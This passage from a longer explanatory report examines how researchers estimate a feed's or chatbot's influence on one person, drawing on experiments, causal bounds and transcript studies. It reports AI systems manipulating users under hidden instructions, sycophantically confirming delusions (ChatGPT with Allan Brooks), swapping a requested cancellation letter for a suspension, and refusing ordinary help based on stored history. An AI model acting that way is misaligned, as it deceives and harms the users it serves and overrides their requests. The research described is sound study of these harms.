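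### Telling people during the conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* presents an interface, DISARM, that exposes manipulative tactics during a conversation rather than afterward. In the paper's experiment, 488 people asked an AI model for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The model had secret instructions to steer them toward something harmful, such as risky decisions with their money.

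About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. After the chatbot's third reply, the others saw a notice that it could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag appeared under each manipulative reply. They could open the reply to see the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic, its possible effect on them and the hidden aim it might serve.

Participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after the conversation. Their ratings moved 15.3 points toward the model's goal in the ordinary chat and 3.3 points, or 78% less, with the disclosures.

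Timing cannot be the whole explanation, because the "Sponsored" labels in the bookshop also appeared during the conversation and made little difference. The labels marked a product, while DISARM showed people how particular sentences could influence them. It also warned them outright that the chatbot might be manipulating them, and few people want advice from a manipulator. But the experiments used different tasks and models, so comparing the results can't show how much of the benefit came from the explanations.

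The 78% is also a best case. DISARM could identify the model's tactics because the model recorded them as it planned each reply. A company could build that into its own assistant, but an outside tool would have to recognize the tactics from the text, which the researchers tried and found unreliable. Some participants may also have understated how much the chatbot swayed them, since admitting it is more embarrassing after a warning.

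This experiment also included a debriefing, which allows a partial comparison between early and late disclosure. After the conversation, the researchers told everyone that the model had manipulated them and toward what goal. Participants then rated its advice again on five measures, including accuracy and bias. Opinions of the advice fell in both groups. On three measures, they fell more sharply among people who had used the ordinary chat, who were learning of the manipulation for the first time.

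Even then, the people from the ordinary chat thought better of the advice than those who had seen the disclosures all along. Both groups now knew the model's objective, so the late disclosure had narrowed the gap without closing it. The researchers did not repeat the question about the statement itself, so the debriefing may have reversed most of the 15-point shift or none of it. A person can easily think less of an adviser and still believe what the adviser persuaded her of.

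## Estimating what a person would have believed without the system

After the debriefing, people in Salvi and colleagues' experimental bookshop knew which books had sponsors, but not which ones they would have picked without the persuasion. Every attempt to estimate a system's effect on a particular person has this problem, because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the system. Researchers have to infer the missing case from other people or from a model.

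### Individual and average effects

In the usual notation, Y(1) is what a person believes or does under the system's influence, and Y(0) is what the same person would have believed or done without it. The individual effect is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). For Ines, whose support for the driving charge ended at 60, Y(1) is 60 and Y(0) is unknown.

A randomized experiment can estimate the average effect, which is the mean of these differences across a group. Because chance decides who gets the influence, the two groups would probably have ended up with similar beliefs if researchers had treated them alike. Researchers can therefore use the group without the influence to estimate what the other group would have believed on average without it, but not what any one person would have believed.

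The same average can come from very different individual effects. Suppose a feed raises support for the charge by 2 points on average among 100 people. It might have moved everyone up by 2 points, moved ten people up by 20 points and nobody else, or moved 60 people up by 10 points and 40 people down by 10. The average alone doesn't show whether the feed changed Ines's support, by how much, or in which direction.

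Measuring each person's belief before and after is of limited help. In *Just the Facts* (2026), a study of conversations in which an AI argued against conspiracy theories, researchers asked participants whose belief had fallen what had persuaded them. Most of the 584 people whose answers they analyzed credited the facts, evidence and logic that the AI had tailored to them. These answers are good evidence of what people found convincing. But a drop between two ratings, like Ines's rise from 40 to 60, doesn't measure the AI's effect on that person. Some of the drop may only reflect that people give a slightly different number each time.

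### The chance that the influence was necessary

When the outcome is a yes or a no, such as whether someone picked a sponsored book, statisticians can say a little more by using the probability of necessity. This is the chance that the outcome would not have occurred without the influence, given that both did occur. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) illustrates it with Alice, who took a drug for three years and developed diabetes. Alice wants to know whether she would be healthy if she had never taken the drug, whereas someone deciding whether to start it wants to know how much it raises the risk. A user looking back at a feed or a chatbot has the same kind of question as Alice.

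Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, worked out how far data can answer it. Let p1 be the share of people with the outcome among those who got the influence, and p0 the share among those who did not. If chance decided who got the influence, then:

- the probability of necessity is at least (p1 − p0) / p1, or 0 if that is negative
- it is at most (1 − p0) / p1, or 1 if that is larger.

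In the bookshop, 61.2% of people picked a sponsored book when the assistant was persuading them, compared with 26.8% when it only placed sponsored books first. The lower bound is (0.612 − 0.268) / 0.612 = 0.56. The formula for the upper bound gives (1 − 0.268) / 0.612 = 1.20, which is capped at 1.

It is easier to see why with 100 shoppers. Under persuasion, about 61 of them pick a sponsored book, and with placement alone about 27 would. At most, all 27 are among the 61, which leaves 34 people whom the persuasion won over, or 56% of the 61. At the other extreme, none of the 27 are among the 61. They would then all be among the 39 people who turned the sponsored books down under persuasion, and all 61 sponsored picks would be due to the persuasion. The totals look the same either way. So the researchers could tell a participant who had picked a sponsored book only that the chance she would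 not have done so without the persuasion was "between 56 and 100 percent". (This counts someone whom the assistant talked out of one sponsored book and into another as unaffected.)

If we assume that persuasion never puts anyone off a sponsored book, the range narrows to a single number, 56%. Tian and Pearl call this assumption monotonicity. It is a strong one here, because about a fifth of the participants noticed some bias, and a hard sell can drive people away. If what people picked under persuasion had nothing to do with what they would have picked otherwise, the probability would be 73%, the share who avoid sponsored books under placement alone. A higher figure would mean that persuasion worked less well on people who would have picked a sponsored book anyway than on everyone else, which seems unlikely. A figure between 56% and 73% is a reasonable guess, but it rests on a judgment about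 shoppers that the experiment cannot test.

The other two persuasion versions of the shop give lower minimums:

| Version, compared with placement only | Picked a sponsored book | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 56% | 100% |
| Labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 52% | 100% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 34% | 100% |

Whether the lower bound exceeds 50% can matter in court. Some American courts have asked whether an exposure at least doubled the risk of an injury, because a doubled risk implies a probability of necessity of at least 50%, or "more probable than not". Zhang and colleagues cite a federal court in California that required this in a case about silicone breast implants. Plain persuasion would pass such a test and concealed persuasion would fail it. But failing doesn't show that the persuasion probably made no difference, since the upper bound is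 still 100%.

These bounds also treat the published shares as exact, but with about 400 people in each version of the shop, sampling error matters. A rough calculation from the published standard errors puts the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the plain persuasion version near 50%.

### Narrowing the range

Knowing more about each person can narrow the bounds. In an example adapted from Zhang and colleagues, half of a feed's users are cyclists and half are drivers. With the feed, 40% of cyclists and 10% of drivers support a driving charge. Without it, 10% of cyclists and 80% of drivers would. The feed therefore lowers overall support from 45% to 25%, and from these totals alone, the simple lower bound on the share of users it won over is zero.

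Analyzing the two groups separately gives a different result. Among 100 cyclists with the feed, 40 support the charge, and at least 30 of them would not have supported it otherwise. Among 100 drivers, 10 support it, and all of them might have done so anyway. The feed therefore accounts for the support of at least 30 of the 50 supporters, or 60%. If the analyst doesn't know which group a supporter belongs to, the minimum probability that she supports the charge because of the feed is 60%. It is 75% if she is known to be a cyclist and zero if she is known to be a driver. All three figures are correct because each is based on different information about her.

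With real data, the bounds usually narrow less. Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, derived narrower bounds from this kind of background information. *Bottleneck strata for bounds on probabilities of causation* (2026) reports the effect in a breast cancer study of 192 patients. The adjustment narrowed the bounds on a related quantity, the chance that a patient would have the outcome with the exposure and not without it, from 0–23.7% to 0–16.8%.

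Combining an experiment with records of what people chose for themselves can help much more. Tian and Pearl illustrate this with an invented lawsuit over Mr. A, who took a painkiller and died. In an experiment, 16 of every 1,000 patients died with the drug and 14 without it. This alone suggests a probability of necessity of 12.5%, so the drug was probably not to blame. Outside the experiment, 2 of the 1,000 patients who chose the drug died, as did 28 of the 1,000 who chose not to take it. At the experiment's rate of 14 deaths per 1,000 without the drug, 28 of these 2,000 patients would have died if nobody had taken it. The 28 deaths among those who avoided the drug account for all of these, so neither of the two who died after taking it would have died without it. The probability of necessity for Mr. A is therefore 100%.

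Tian and Pearl chose their numbers to illustrate the point, and real data will rarely be so neat. Still, a platform is unusually well placed to use this method, because it constantly runs experiments on its feed and also knows which settings its users chose for themselves. Outside researchers seldom have both kinds of data.

### Two experiments on X

Bounds depend on the quality of the experiments behind them, and experiments are harder to run on feeds than in a made-up bookshop. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran one on X without the platform's help, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026). In the summer of 2023, they paid American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, assigned at random. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user doesn't follow and reorders the rest. About three quarters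 of the 4,965 people who finished had already been using the algorithmic feed, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching it on and of switching it off.

Switching on the algorithmic feed moved people toward more conservative positions. Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithmic feed considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological one. The people assigned to the algorithmic feed were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty and hostility toward the other party did not change detectably.

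Switching the algorithm off did not reverse any of this. People who moved from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one held much the same opinions as those who kept the algorithm. A likely reason is that the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Users who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and a chronological feed shows posts from whoever the user follows. At the end of the study, the researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would contain a share of posts from conservative accounts 9 percentage points higher than the feeds of people who had never switched.

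The contrast might also arise because people who had chosen the chronological feed differed from those who had stayed with the default. The researchers still found the contrast after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, but they could not rule out differences in personality. The study also covered only one platform during one summer.

The asymmetry makes it harder for people to work out afterwards whether a feed influenced them. If Ines switched off profiling for a month and her opinion stayed the same, she couldn't conclude that her feed had never influenced her. It could already have changed her opinion and which accounts she follows, and those changes could persist after she switched it off. Switching it off therefore can't recover Y(0), which is what she would have believed if she had never had the feed.

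The bounds are also much wider here than in the bookshop. For someone who thought the investigations unacceptable after seven weeks with the algorithm, the minimum is (0.252 − 0.196) / 0.252, or 22%, and the maximum is again 100%. These figures are for people the researchers assigned to the algorithm, roughly 85–90% of whom used it as asked. Most people who hold a political opinion would hold it with any feed, so even an effect large enough to matter in an election gives an individual very little evidence about whether the feed shaped their own opinion.

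In the other experiment, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed people's exposure to one kind of political post on X (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024, later published in *Science*). Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed before they saw it. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of partisan hostility or antidemocratic attitudes, such as support for political violence, and flagged posts that showed at least four. After three days without changes, the extension spent a week moving flagged posts down some people's feeds and adding more of them to other people's. Comparison groups kept their normal feeds.

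The 1,256 people who finished rated their feelings toward the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts warmed these feelings by 2.11 degrees on average, and seeing more cooled them by 2.48 degrees. The researchers calculate that Americans' feelings toward the other party normally take about three years to change that much. However, both confidence intervals come close to zero, and the one for warming runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. The experiment did not test whether the change lasted.

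Afterward, 74.2% of participants said they had noticed no effect of the extension on their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. So these participants could not have reported the influence themselves, and the researchers could describe it only for the group. The researchers could truthfully have told a participant that extra hostile posts cooled the feelings of people like her by about 2.5 degrees on average, but they would have been guessing if they had said her own feelings cooled by that amount.

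### Learning preference shifts from logs

Experiments cover a few weeks and one change at a time. A company that wants to know how its feed affects people over a year, or how a different feed would have affected them, needs a model of how preferences change. Some researchers take such models from psychology or from the study of how opinions spread, and others learn them from data, as *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to learn such a model from data.

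The method starts from logs of what the system offered each user and what she chose. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume that the better an item fits a user's current preferences, the more likely she is to choose it. They then train a neural network on the logs. At each step, the network estimates the user's preferences from everything she has seen and chosen so far, and the assumed rule turns this estimate into a prediction of her next choice. Training adjusts the network to better predict the choices users actually made. In this way, the network learns how preferences tend to change after different kinds of recommendations.

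To forecast how users' preferences would change under a recommender system that nobody has deployed, the researchers test it on a model of the user. At each step, the system offers some items, the model picks one as the user might, the pick is added to the history, and the network updates its estimate of the user's preferences. The researchers then average the results over many runs.

To tell worrying shifts from ordinary ones, the researchers call a shift "natural" if it would have happened under a recommender that picks items at random, which they treat as a rough substitute for having no recommender. To measure how far a system has moved users from their natural preferences, they score the items users chose against both the preferences users have under the system and the preferences they would have had under the random recommender. A large gap between the two scores means that users are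 enjoying items they would not have cared for under the random one.

They tested two kinds of recommender system, one that maximizes immediate engagement and one that uses reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the long run. They also trained a version of each with a penalty for shifting preferences. The main results were:

| Engagement, judged by | Immediate | Long-run | Immediate, with penalty | Long-run, with penalty |
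|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Their initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Their "natural" preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

The long-run system without a penalty scores best on user engagement alone. But the choices it led users to make score below zero when judged by their initial preferences, or by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. Its distance from the natural path is 7.49 − (−1.09), or 8.58. The penalty reduces that distance to 0.71 but lowers engagement by about 30%.

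These users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the rules by which their preferences changed, based on an economic theory in which people drift toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. A preference was a direction on a circle, and each history was ten steps long. The researchers also designed the simulation so that a long-run system would benefit from manipulating users. Simulation made sense because researchers can check an estimate of someone's preferences only if they know the true ones. But the table shows only what the method can detect under conditions that suit it, and is not evidence that any real feed shifts preferences this way.

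The scores in the table also come from the simulated users' true rules, which a company would not have for its customers. When the researchers scored the same unpenalized long-run system with the model they had learned from logs, its distance from the natural path was 3.53 instead of 8.58. The penalized system still scored as safer under the learned model, so the model would have helped a designer choose between the two. But a user who relied on it to learn how far the system had moved her would have seen a figure less than half the true one.

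### Asking how one user would have changed

The method described so far forecasts how a new system would affect users from now on. Ines instead wants to know how this user's preferences would have developed if the user had started with the other system, a question Carroll and colleagues take up in an appendix. A forecast that starts from today can't answer that question, because today's preferences already reflect the old system's influence.

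Two networks split the task. The first estimates a user's initial preferences from all her later choices. If Ines picked cycling videos whenever they appeared in her first weeks and only later began to pick posts about traffic policy, the network would infer that the interest in cycling came first. The second network starts from this estimate and predicts what would have happened under the alternative system. Since nobody has data on histories that never happened, the researchers train the second network to reconstruct users' real histories from their estimated starting points, then use it to predict histories under the alternative system.

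The procedure estimates the user's initial preferences but does not recover the rest of her state of mind, such as what she expected the feed to show her next. The paper does not report how accurate the procedure is for one person. In the experiments, the researchers needed counterfactuals only for the random recommender, which ignores what users do, so they could use a shortcut that estimates natural preferences across the whole user base. The procedure for individual users, which is the part of the method closest to what Ines wants, therefore has the least evidence behind it.

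### Real viewers and artificial ones

Later studies have applied similar ideas to real people, but they mostly measure behavior rather than beliefs. In *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues trained a model on the viewing histories of two million Netflix users, then simulated what they would have watched under other recommender systems. In the simulations, engagement fell by 16% with random recommendations, by 12% when the system recommended whatever was most popular, and by 4% with the type of algorithm Netflix used ten years earlier.

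They also compared the model with a real experiment, which Carroll and colleagues could not do. Netflix had randomly shown some users more of certain categories and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles had a correlation of 0.86 with the experiment's results. That is impressive for a model of human choices, though all of the researchers had worked for Netflix. The comparison also tests only what people watch, and someone can watch more crime dramas for a month without coming to prefer them.

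One of their results should make users cautious about inferring influence from an exposure record. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are far more likely to watch it than an average user who doesn't get the recommendation. About 51% of that difference is because the system picks people who were already inclined to watch. Another 42% is because a recommendation has more effect on those people, and only 7% is the effect it would have on anyone. If Ines noticed that she had watched most of what her feed suggested, roughly half of that pattern might reflect the system picking titles she was already inclined to watch.

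Watts (2023), in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, used bots to supply the missing half of the comparison. Some bots replayed the viewing histories of real YouTube users, while their counterparts followed the same history up to a point and then followed the system's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations saw less partisan content than the real users had chosen. This method provides a proper counterfactual for what one person saw, but not for what they believed, because bots, like the artificial users in audits, have no opinions to compare.

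One could ask language models that imitate users for their opinions, but the answers may not solve that problem. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 such artificial users browsed a catalog that recommended only action and horror films. After more than 20 pages, they tended to rate these genres higher than before and very different genres lower. Repeated exposure affects people in a similar way, but a language model is trained on many descriptions of human behavior and may simply be reproducing them. The paper calls for more validation.

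Other evidence also suggests caution about simulated users. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that giving a simulated user a trait that should affect only how long she browses also changes what she likes. *Beyond Offline A/B Testing* (2026) compares simulated users with real tests of a food recommendation service, which is the right kind of check, but leaves lasting changes in preferences for future work. Simulated users may soon be good enough to help companies compare designs, but nobody has shown that one can stand in for a particular person, such as a woman who spent 18 months reading about a driving charge.

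### Without which system?

Every estimate depends on what the analyst takes "without the system" to mean, as with the four comparisons for Ines. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as the baseline, and Gauthier and colleagues used a chronological feed. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), which reports a Netflix experiment, compared the company's regular algorithm, which kept improving, with a version frozen for 60 days. The experiment therefore measured the effect of two months of updates rather than the effect of the whole system.

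Random recommendations are a flawed stand-in for life without the system because they can also distort a person's interests. Carroll and colleagues used them because the ideal comparison, people who could take in everything on offer and choose freely, doesn't exist. But a random feed would show Ines cricket scores and knitting patterns in languages she can't read. If she lost interest in local politics as a result, that would hardly show what she would have cared about without the system. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which proposes a limit on how far an AI system may move people from a reference path, acknowledges that the right reference depends on a person's culture and stage of life.

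The choice of baseline also lets companies make their influence look smaller. The minimum probability that the bookshop's persuasion was necessary is 63% compared with the ordinary search page and 56% compared with placement in a chat. A company that used its concealed persuasion as the baseline would get 33%, and all three figures would be arithmetically correct. With the invented numbers for Ines, changing the baseline can even change the answer from no to yes. She would have ended above 50, and so in favor of the charge, with a date-ordered feed or a more balanced chatbot, but at 49 with neither system.

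A sensible rule would be to compare the system with an alternative the user could have had, such as a feed without profiling, and to choose that alternative before looking at the results. The chosen alternative would still not suit every purpose, since someone wondering whether to quit social media needs to know about life without any feed.

### Influence from before the log and from other people

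A system may have influenced a user's preferences before the log begins. Suppose Ines had used the feed for four years, but the company kept only the last 18 months of data. The backward-looking network of Carroll and colleagues would estimate her preferences at the start of the log and treat them as her own, including any influence from the first two and a half years. The experiment on X suggests that this estimate could miss most of the feed's influence, if the main effect comes early and then persists.

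The system's behavior also depends on its past. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a large field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign for a socially useful purpose. The recommender system learned from users' reactions to the campaign, and their feeds and engagement remained different after it ended. A user asking what had influenced her would have to choose between the campaign, the algorithm that learned from it, and her own clicks in between. Tian and Pearl warn that the probability of necessity is too crude for such chains of events, where the route from cause to effect matters.

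An ordinary randomized experiment also assumes that what happens to one person does not depend on which version other people get. That was true in the bookshop, where everyone shopped alone, but it can fail on a social network. A friend whose feed convinced her of the charge may repeat the arguments to Ines over dinner, influencing Ines whatever her own settings are. In the X experiment, people with chronological feeds still read posts by authors who had learned what the algorithm rewards. The experiment therefore estimates what changes when one person switches feeds while most of the platform stays as it is. Removing the algorithm for everyone could have a larger or smaller effect.

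Platforms could partly get around this by randomizing whole cities, so that most of a person's friends would have the same version. Researchers are also simulating entire networks, in which artificial users post, follow each other and receive recommendations. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) reviews several of these simulations. They are a reasonable way to study how influence spreads, but all the doubts about artificial users still apply, and there are new ones about whether these users affect each other as real people do.

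A feed can also change someone's opinion even if a friend would have changed it later anyway. Suppose the feed convinced Ines in March and her friend would have convinced her in April. The feed was not necessary for the opinion she held at the end of the year. The friend was not necessary either, because the feed had already convinced her. An account that listed only the necessary causes of her change of mind would leave out both.

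### What a personal report could say

Users would probably like a single number, and software can easily produce one. A company could run Ines's data through a model and tell her that her feed had moved her by 6.3 points. That figure would be an average over people who resembled her in whatever ways the company had recorded, but the decimal would make it look like a measurement of Ines herself. She might blame the feed for an opinion she had reached on her own, or dismiss a real influence because the number looked small.

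An average for a group is more relevant to its members than the overall average, but it still doesn't estimate the effect on any one person. In the X experiment, the overall shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved, so a Democrat told only the overall average would be misled. But the researchers considered their sample too small to test such differences reliably, and dividing people into smaller groups leaves fewer people in each average.

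A more honest report to Ines would describe the comparison, the group and the uncertainty. The company might tell her that in a test with 40,000 users, people with the profiled feed were about 3 points more in favor of the charge than people with a date-ordered one. The true average difference was probably between 1 and 5 points, and the difference was larger among people who watched cycling videos. The report would add that the feed might have changed her own opinion by much more than that, not at all, or in the other direction.

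A company that insisted on giving personal figures could at least measure how wrong they were. Before a test began, it could use each person's history to predict what they would think of the charge after six months with a date-ordered feed. It could then compare those predictions with the answers of the people who got that feed. Because the company assigned the feeds at random, its predictions would be about equally far off for everyone else, and any error in predicting Y(0) causes an error of the same size in the estimate of the individual effect. If the predictions typically missed by 15 points, the company would know it had no basis for telling Ines that her feed had moved her by 6.3.

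## Reading influence back from chatbot transcripts

Ines can review her chatbot's influence more easily than her feed's because she already has most of the record. Assistants generally keep conversations in a user's account until she deletes them. Her 30 conversations about the driving charge show both sides in order, so she can see who first raised each argument and how she responded. A feed's viewing history shows only that a post reached her screen.

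A transcript usually omits the company's standing instructions to the model, and it may not show what the assistant had stored about the user from earlier conversations, though both can shape the replies. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, collected public complaints about assistants that let a user's history override their current request. An engineering student reported that an assistant refused to help choose electrical components when the student was logged in to an established account, but gave detailed help when the student was signed out. Yang acknowledges that one pair of sessions can't prove the stored history made the difference. But a user who saw only the first transcript would have had no reason to suspect that it did.

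### What 1.5 million conversations contained

In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analyzed about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, during one week of December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define more narrowly than influence. A person is disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

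The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An assistant could disempower her by convincing her that the forest is only scrubland, by pressuring her to rank economic needs above the environment when she otherwise wouldn't, or by writing a public comment for her that fails to express her view. Correcting a false belief would also influence her, but it would not disempower her.

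It is rarely clear from a transcript what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured a conversation's potential to lead to one of these distortions. A small model first filtered out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, which left 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each type of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. For example, "severe" reality distortion potential meant that Claude had confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information. Where the potential was at least moderate, the model also checked for signs that the distortion had actually happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or expressing regret.

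| Type of distortion | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 conversations | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgments | Between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 | None found |
| Actions | About 1 in 6,000 | About 1 in 5,600 |

Futurism confused the two columns when it reported that one in 1,300 conversations "led to reality distortion". That figure counts conversations that could have led to it. The figures in the last column are probably underestimates, because many people whom an assistant misleads never mention it in the chat. Although the rates are low, Sharma and colleagues calculate that an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for reality distortion.

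The problems were concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some type of distortion, compared with less than 1% of those on software development. Claude emphatically agreed with users' existing suspicions more often than it made things up, which it seldom did. These suspicions were most commonly about what another person was thinking or feeling. Users then built on Claude's agreement and returned for more of it.

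### Ratings and regret

Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, so the researchers instead studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, especially from about June, but stayed below 10%. Anthropic had released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before June, but the rise continued over several months, and the mix of people who leave ratings may also have changed. For instance, as models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people will leave ratings to complain about them, and personal conversations will make up more of the sample.

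Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with potential for distortion, and also to those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. This isn't very surprising, since a person may well be grateful to a chatbot that agrees with her suspicions about her colleagues.

Ratings were much lower when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to go against their values. In one group of about 50 cases, people had sent partners, exes or relatives messages that Claude had written or coached, and many regretted it immediately. They wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". But regret was one of the signs the model used to find these cases, so the low ratings are partly a result of how the cases were selected. The study can't show how often people regret sending an AI's words, because someone who was happy with the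 result, or who regretted it a month later, would probably not return to the same chat to say so.

Regret was much less common in another group of about 50 cases, in which users had adopted conspiracy theories and similar false beliefs that Claude had endorsed. Most still held these beliefs, and some had lost money or ended relationships because of them. A company that told users how its AI had influenced them only after they complained would therefore miss many of the people who most needed to know.

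### What a classifier cannot tell from the text

These figures depend on how accurately one model rates conversations. On 50 test conversations, its ratings matched one person's exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. That is decent agreement, but severe cases are so rare that small errors matter. Roughly 1,140 conversations were rated severe for reality distortion, about 1% of those that passed the first filter. If the model wrongly gave that rating to 1% of the harmless conversations, false alarms could account for nearly all the severe ratings, and 50 test conversations are too few to rule this out. In a separate test, the filter also wrongly discarded about 12% of the conversations that the larger model rated moderate or severe on some measure.

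Another team checked its model's most sensitive labels more thoroughly. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. A language model labeled the messages with 28 codes, such as a chatbot's claim to be sentient. Two of the researchers then read every message the model had flagged as expressing a user's violent thoughts, and confirmed only 82 of 133. The team recommends "healthy uncertainty" about any proportion from such a tool, including those in their own paper.

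Even a perfect reading of a transcript wouldn't establish that the chatbot caused a decision. Suppose a man tells Claude that his neighbors are spying on him, Claude agrees, and he moves out. The transcript shows that Claude agreed before he moved, but he may have been certain before he opened the app. To estimate the difference Claude made, researchers would need to compare him with similar people who got a more skeptical reply. The classifier also can't determine from the transcript alone whether the neighbors were spying or, in another conversation, whether a partner Claude calls manipulative really is.

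Moore and colleagues' results show how hard it can be to tell which way the influence ran. After either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who talk for hours may be more likely to become attached. The chatbots also attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their messages, but everyone in the study had reported harm, so there are no unharmed users to compare with to see whether this much flattery is unusual.

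A transcript is better evidence of whether the assistant did what the user asked than of whether it changed the user's decision. In an experiment with 360 people, Yang tested what happens when an assistant writes a letter suspending an arrangement instead of canceling it as instructed. Three quarters of the participants who received the substitute sent it. Some of those who sent it may have decided suspension was a good idea, but 11 said they still wanted to cancel. Anyone who compares the instruction with the letter can spot the substitution without estimating what the user would otherwise have done.

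### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

One person's transcript can support a much closer analysis than a classifier's totals. In May 2025, Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old father in Toronto with no history of mental illness, came to believe that he had discovered a world-changing mathematical formula with ChatGPT's help. Their conversation took about 300 hours over 21 days and ran to more than a million words. Journalists at The New York Times analyzed the transcript that August. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, then got the full text from Brooks, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals*, and published his own analysis in October.

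The Times traced the episode to an ordinary question about pi, which had come up in a video Brooks's son wanted him to watch. When Brooks remarked that existing methods seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world, ChatGPT praised the insight. Over the following days, the remark grew into a supposed new kind of mathematics.

Brooks had doubts and repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether the discovery was real. It reassured him more than fifty times, according to a clinical discussion of the case by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. He was checking the claim with the same source that had made it. ChatGPT then convinced him that the formula put the world's technological infrastructure in immediate danger. He wrote to warn experts and security agencies, and hardly anyone answered.

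A second opinion finally convinced Brooks that the theory was false. He described it to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which had seen none of the earlier exchange, and Gemini put the chance that it was true at close to zero. But when the Times's reporters had Gemini and Claude continue the existing conversation from various points, both responded much as ChatGPT had. The long conversation history seems to have mattered at least as much as the choice of model.

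Anyone with a transcript can repeat the reporters' test by giving it to another model and seeing what that model would have replied next. This is a partial counterfactual that outsiders can't easily run on a feed. It works for only one reply at a time, because Brooks would have responded differently to a different answer. Models also change. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a test in which a newer ChatGPT model and Claude were more cautious with a simulated delusional user, while Grok and Gemini encouraged the delusions.

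Adler also ran Brooks's conversation through a set of classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published for studying how chatbots affect users emotionally. In a sample of 200 messages, ChatGPT showed unwavering agreement with Brooks in more than 85% and affirmed that he was unique in more than 90%. In an interview with Nolan (2025), for *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, Adler said that OpenAI had tools that could detect the problem but had not connected them to the rest of its safety process.

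Brooks learned little from OpenAI. He wrote to its support team several times, describing the psychological harm and including excerpts. By Adler's account, the replies were mostly generic or irrelevant. They offered advice on personalization settings, and the team did not pass the case to the company's safety staff. OpenAI later told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress. Even if that is true, it doesn't explain to Brooks what had happened in his own conversation.

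The transcript is unusually strong evidence of what caused this belief. The formula took shape in the conversation, so Brooks could hardly have come to believe in it without ChatGPT. It is harder to say why he was drawn in when most users are not. Columbia Magazine reports on researchers who see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis, and who suspect that reported breakdowns involved people already close to serious illness. Dohnány and colleagues put more weight on the interaction, in which a chatbot's tendencies and a vulnerable user's biases reinforce each other. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how much of the belief was due to Brooks and how much to ChatGPT, since each reply depended on the one before it.

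### Following users over several weeks

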